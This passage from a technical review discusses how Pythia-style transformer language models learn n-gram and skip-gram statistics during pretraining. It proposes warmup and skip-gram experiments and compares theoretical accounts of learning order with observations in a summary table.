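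The only optimiser change that researchers have tested on n-gram text is a longer warmup, which didn't consistently change the shape of Pythia's loss curves. Belrose and colleagues retrained the Pythia models with 14 million and 70 million weights, using a warmup of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length. The result is evidence that the fall and rise in loss don't come from the usual warmup schedule. But both versions used the same kind of optimiser, so it doesn't show that the order of learning would stay the same with Muon.

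The experiment could also test the theories' timing. During a linear warmup of W steps, the learning rates of the first s steps add up to an amount proportional to s²/W. If W were ten times longer, reaching the same total would take √10, or about 3.2, times as many steps. If the minimum loss on bigram text moved from step 128 to around step 400, the total learning rate would be a good predictor of when the minimum occurs. A much smaller shift would suggest that something else, such as the number of batches, matters more.

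### Pairs at a distance

Almost all measurements in real pretraining runs use consecutive tokens, so nobody knows whether Pythia learns skip-grams such as "the _ dog" when it learns adjacent pairs, when it learns trigrams, or somewhere in between.

The theorem of Im and colleagues suggests an answer that interaction order alone would not. Its context mapping, Φ, gives each of the k tokens before a position a weight of 1/k, regardless of distance. With 100 earlier tokens, "the" two places back therefore has the same weight, 1/100, as "the" 90 places back. This works well for learning that "pond" makes "fish" more likely, but poorly for learning "the _ dog", where the position of "the" matters.

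To use the exact distance between two tokens, attention has to favour one position over another. The weights that encode relative position, like the query-key matrices, start to grow only at order η⁴. They therefore affect the logits at order η⁷, the same order as three-token interactions. The theory predicts that a model learns pairs of tokens at a fixed distance later than pairs loosely associated by topic, and at about the same stage as triples, although both kinds of pair are second-order.

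This prediction is worth testing because explanations based on interaction order imply something different. If learning order depends on the number of tokens in an interaction, the model should learn strong fixed-distance pairs before triples of similar strength and frequency. Researchers could test this with a few thousand common tokens instead of every possible skip-gram. They could count how often each token follows another with one token between them, then compare those counts with the model's predictions at each checkpoint. They would have to control for the adjacent pair, since in "the big dog" either "the" or "big" could raise the probability of "dog".

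Existing evidence is indirect. The similarity measure used by Michaelov and colleagues sums associations with all earlier words, and the simplest clones used by Rende and colleagues mix distant pairs with triples. Hoogland and colleagues point out that Olsson's group found skip-trigrams in fully trained one-layer models, but the order in which a model learned them can't be determined from the finished model.

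### The accounts compared with the observations

| Account | What it predicts | What researchers observe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional simplicity bias | Networks use low-order statistics first and rely on them less later | Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text falls, rises and then falls again | Good description of the early order; no dates and no second fall |
| First gradients (Im and colleagues) | Adjacent pairs enter the weights first, then distant pairs, then triples | Trained weights match the predicted content; the n-gram phases come after the proof's window and also appear without attention | Plausible start to an explanation, but not a complete one |
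| Layers that build higher orders (Rende and colleagues) | The last layer learns pairs, then earlier layers add higher orders | Clear stages in an artificial language; a similar order but no pauses in GPT-Neo | Well supported in the simplified model; uncertain elsewhere |
| Weight noise (Ren and colleagues) | Higher orders appear as noise in the weights declines | The predicted mixture fits small classifiers once the noise level has been fitted | Untested in language-model pretraining |
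| Near-stationary points (Varre and colleagues) | Training slows if it comes close to an in-context n-gram solution | Small transformers pause; the minimal model in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* barely does; large runs have a smooth average loss | Explains pauses in small tasks, but not the order by itself |
| Slopes that end the unigram pause (Gibson and colleagues) | Longer sequences delay the induction head | True for Markov chains; in web text, longer sequences bring it forward | Doesn't carry over to the dates in language models |
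| Amount of data (Cagnetta and Wyart) | Weaker correlations need more examples | Models use more context as the dataset grows; one Pythia batch is enough to detect common pairs and triples | Better for rare patterns late in training than for the first 1,000 steps |
| Frequency and loss reduction | Models first learn whatever is common or saves the most bits | Facts with deeper evidence take longer even when they appear equally often | Probably part of the cause; no test has isolated it |
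| Compression (Marty and colleagues) | A complex rule replaces a simple one when enough data repays its description | Networks switch between clues to handwritten digits in the predicted sequence | Untested for n-gram order |
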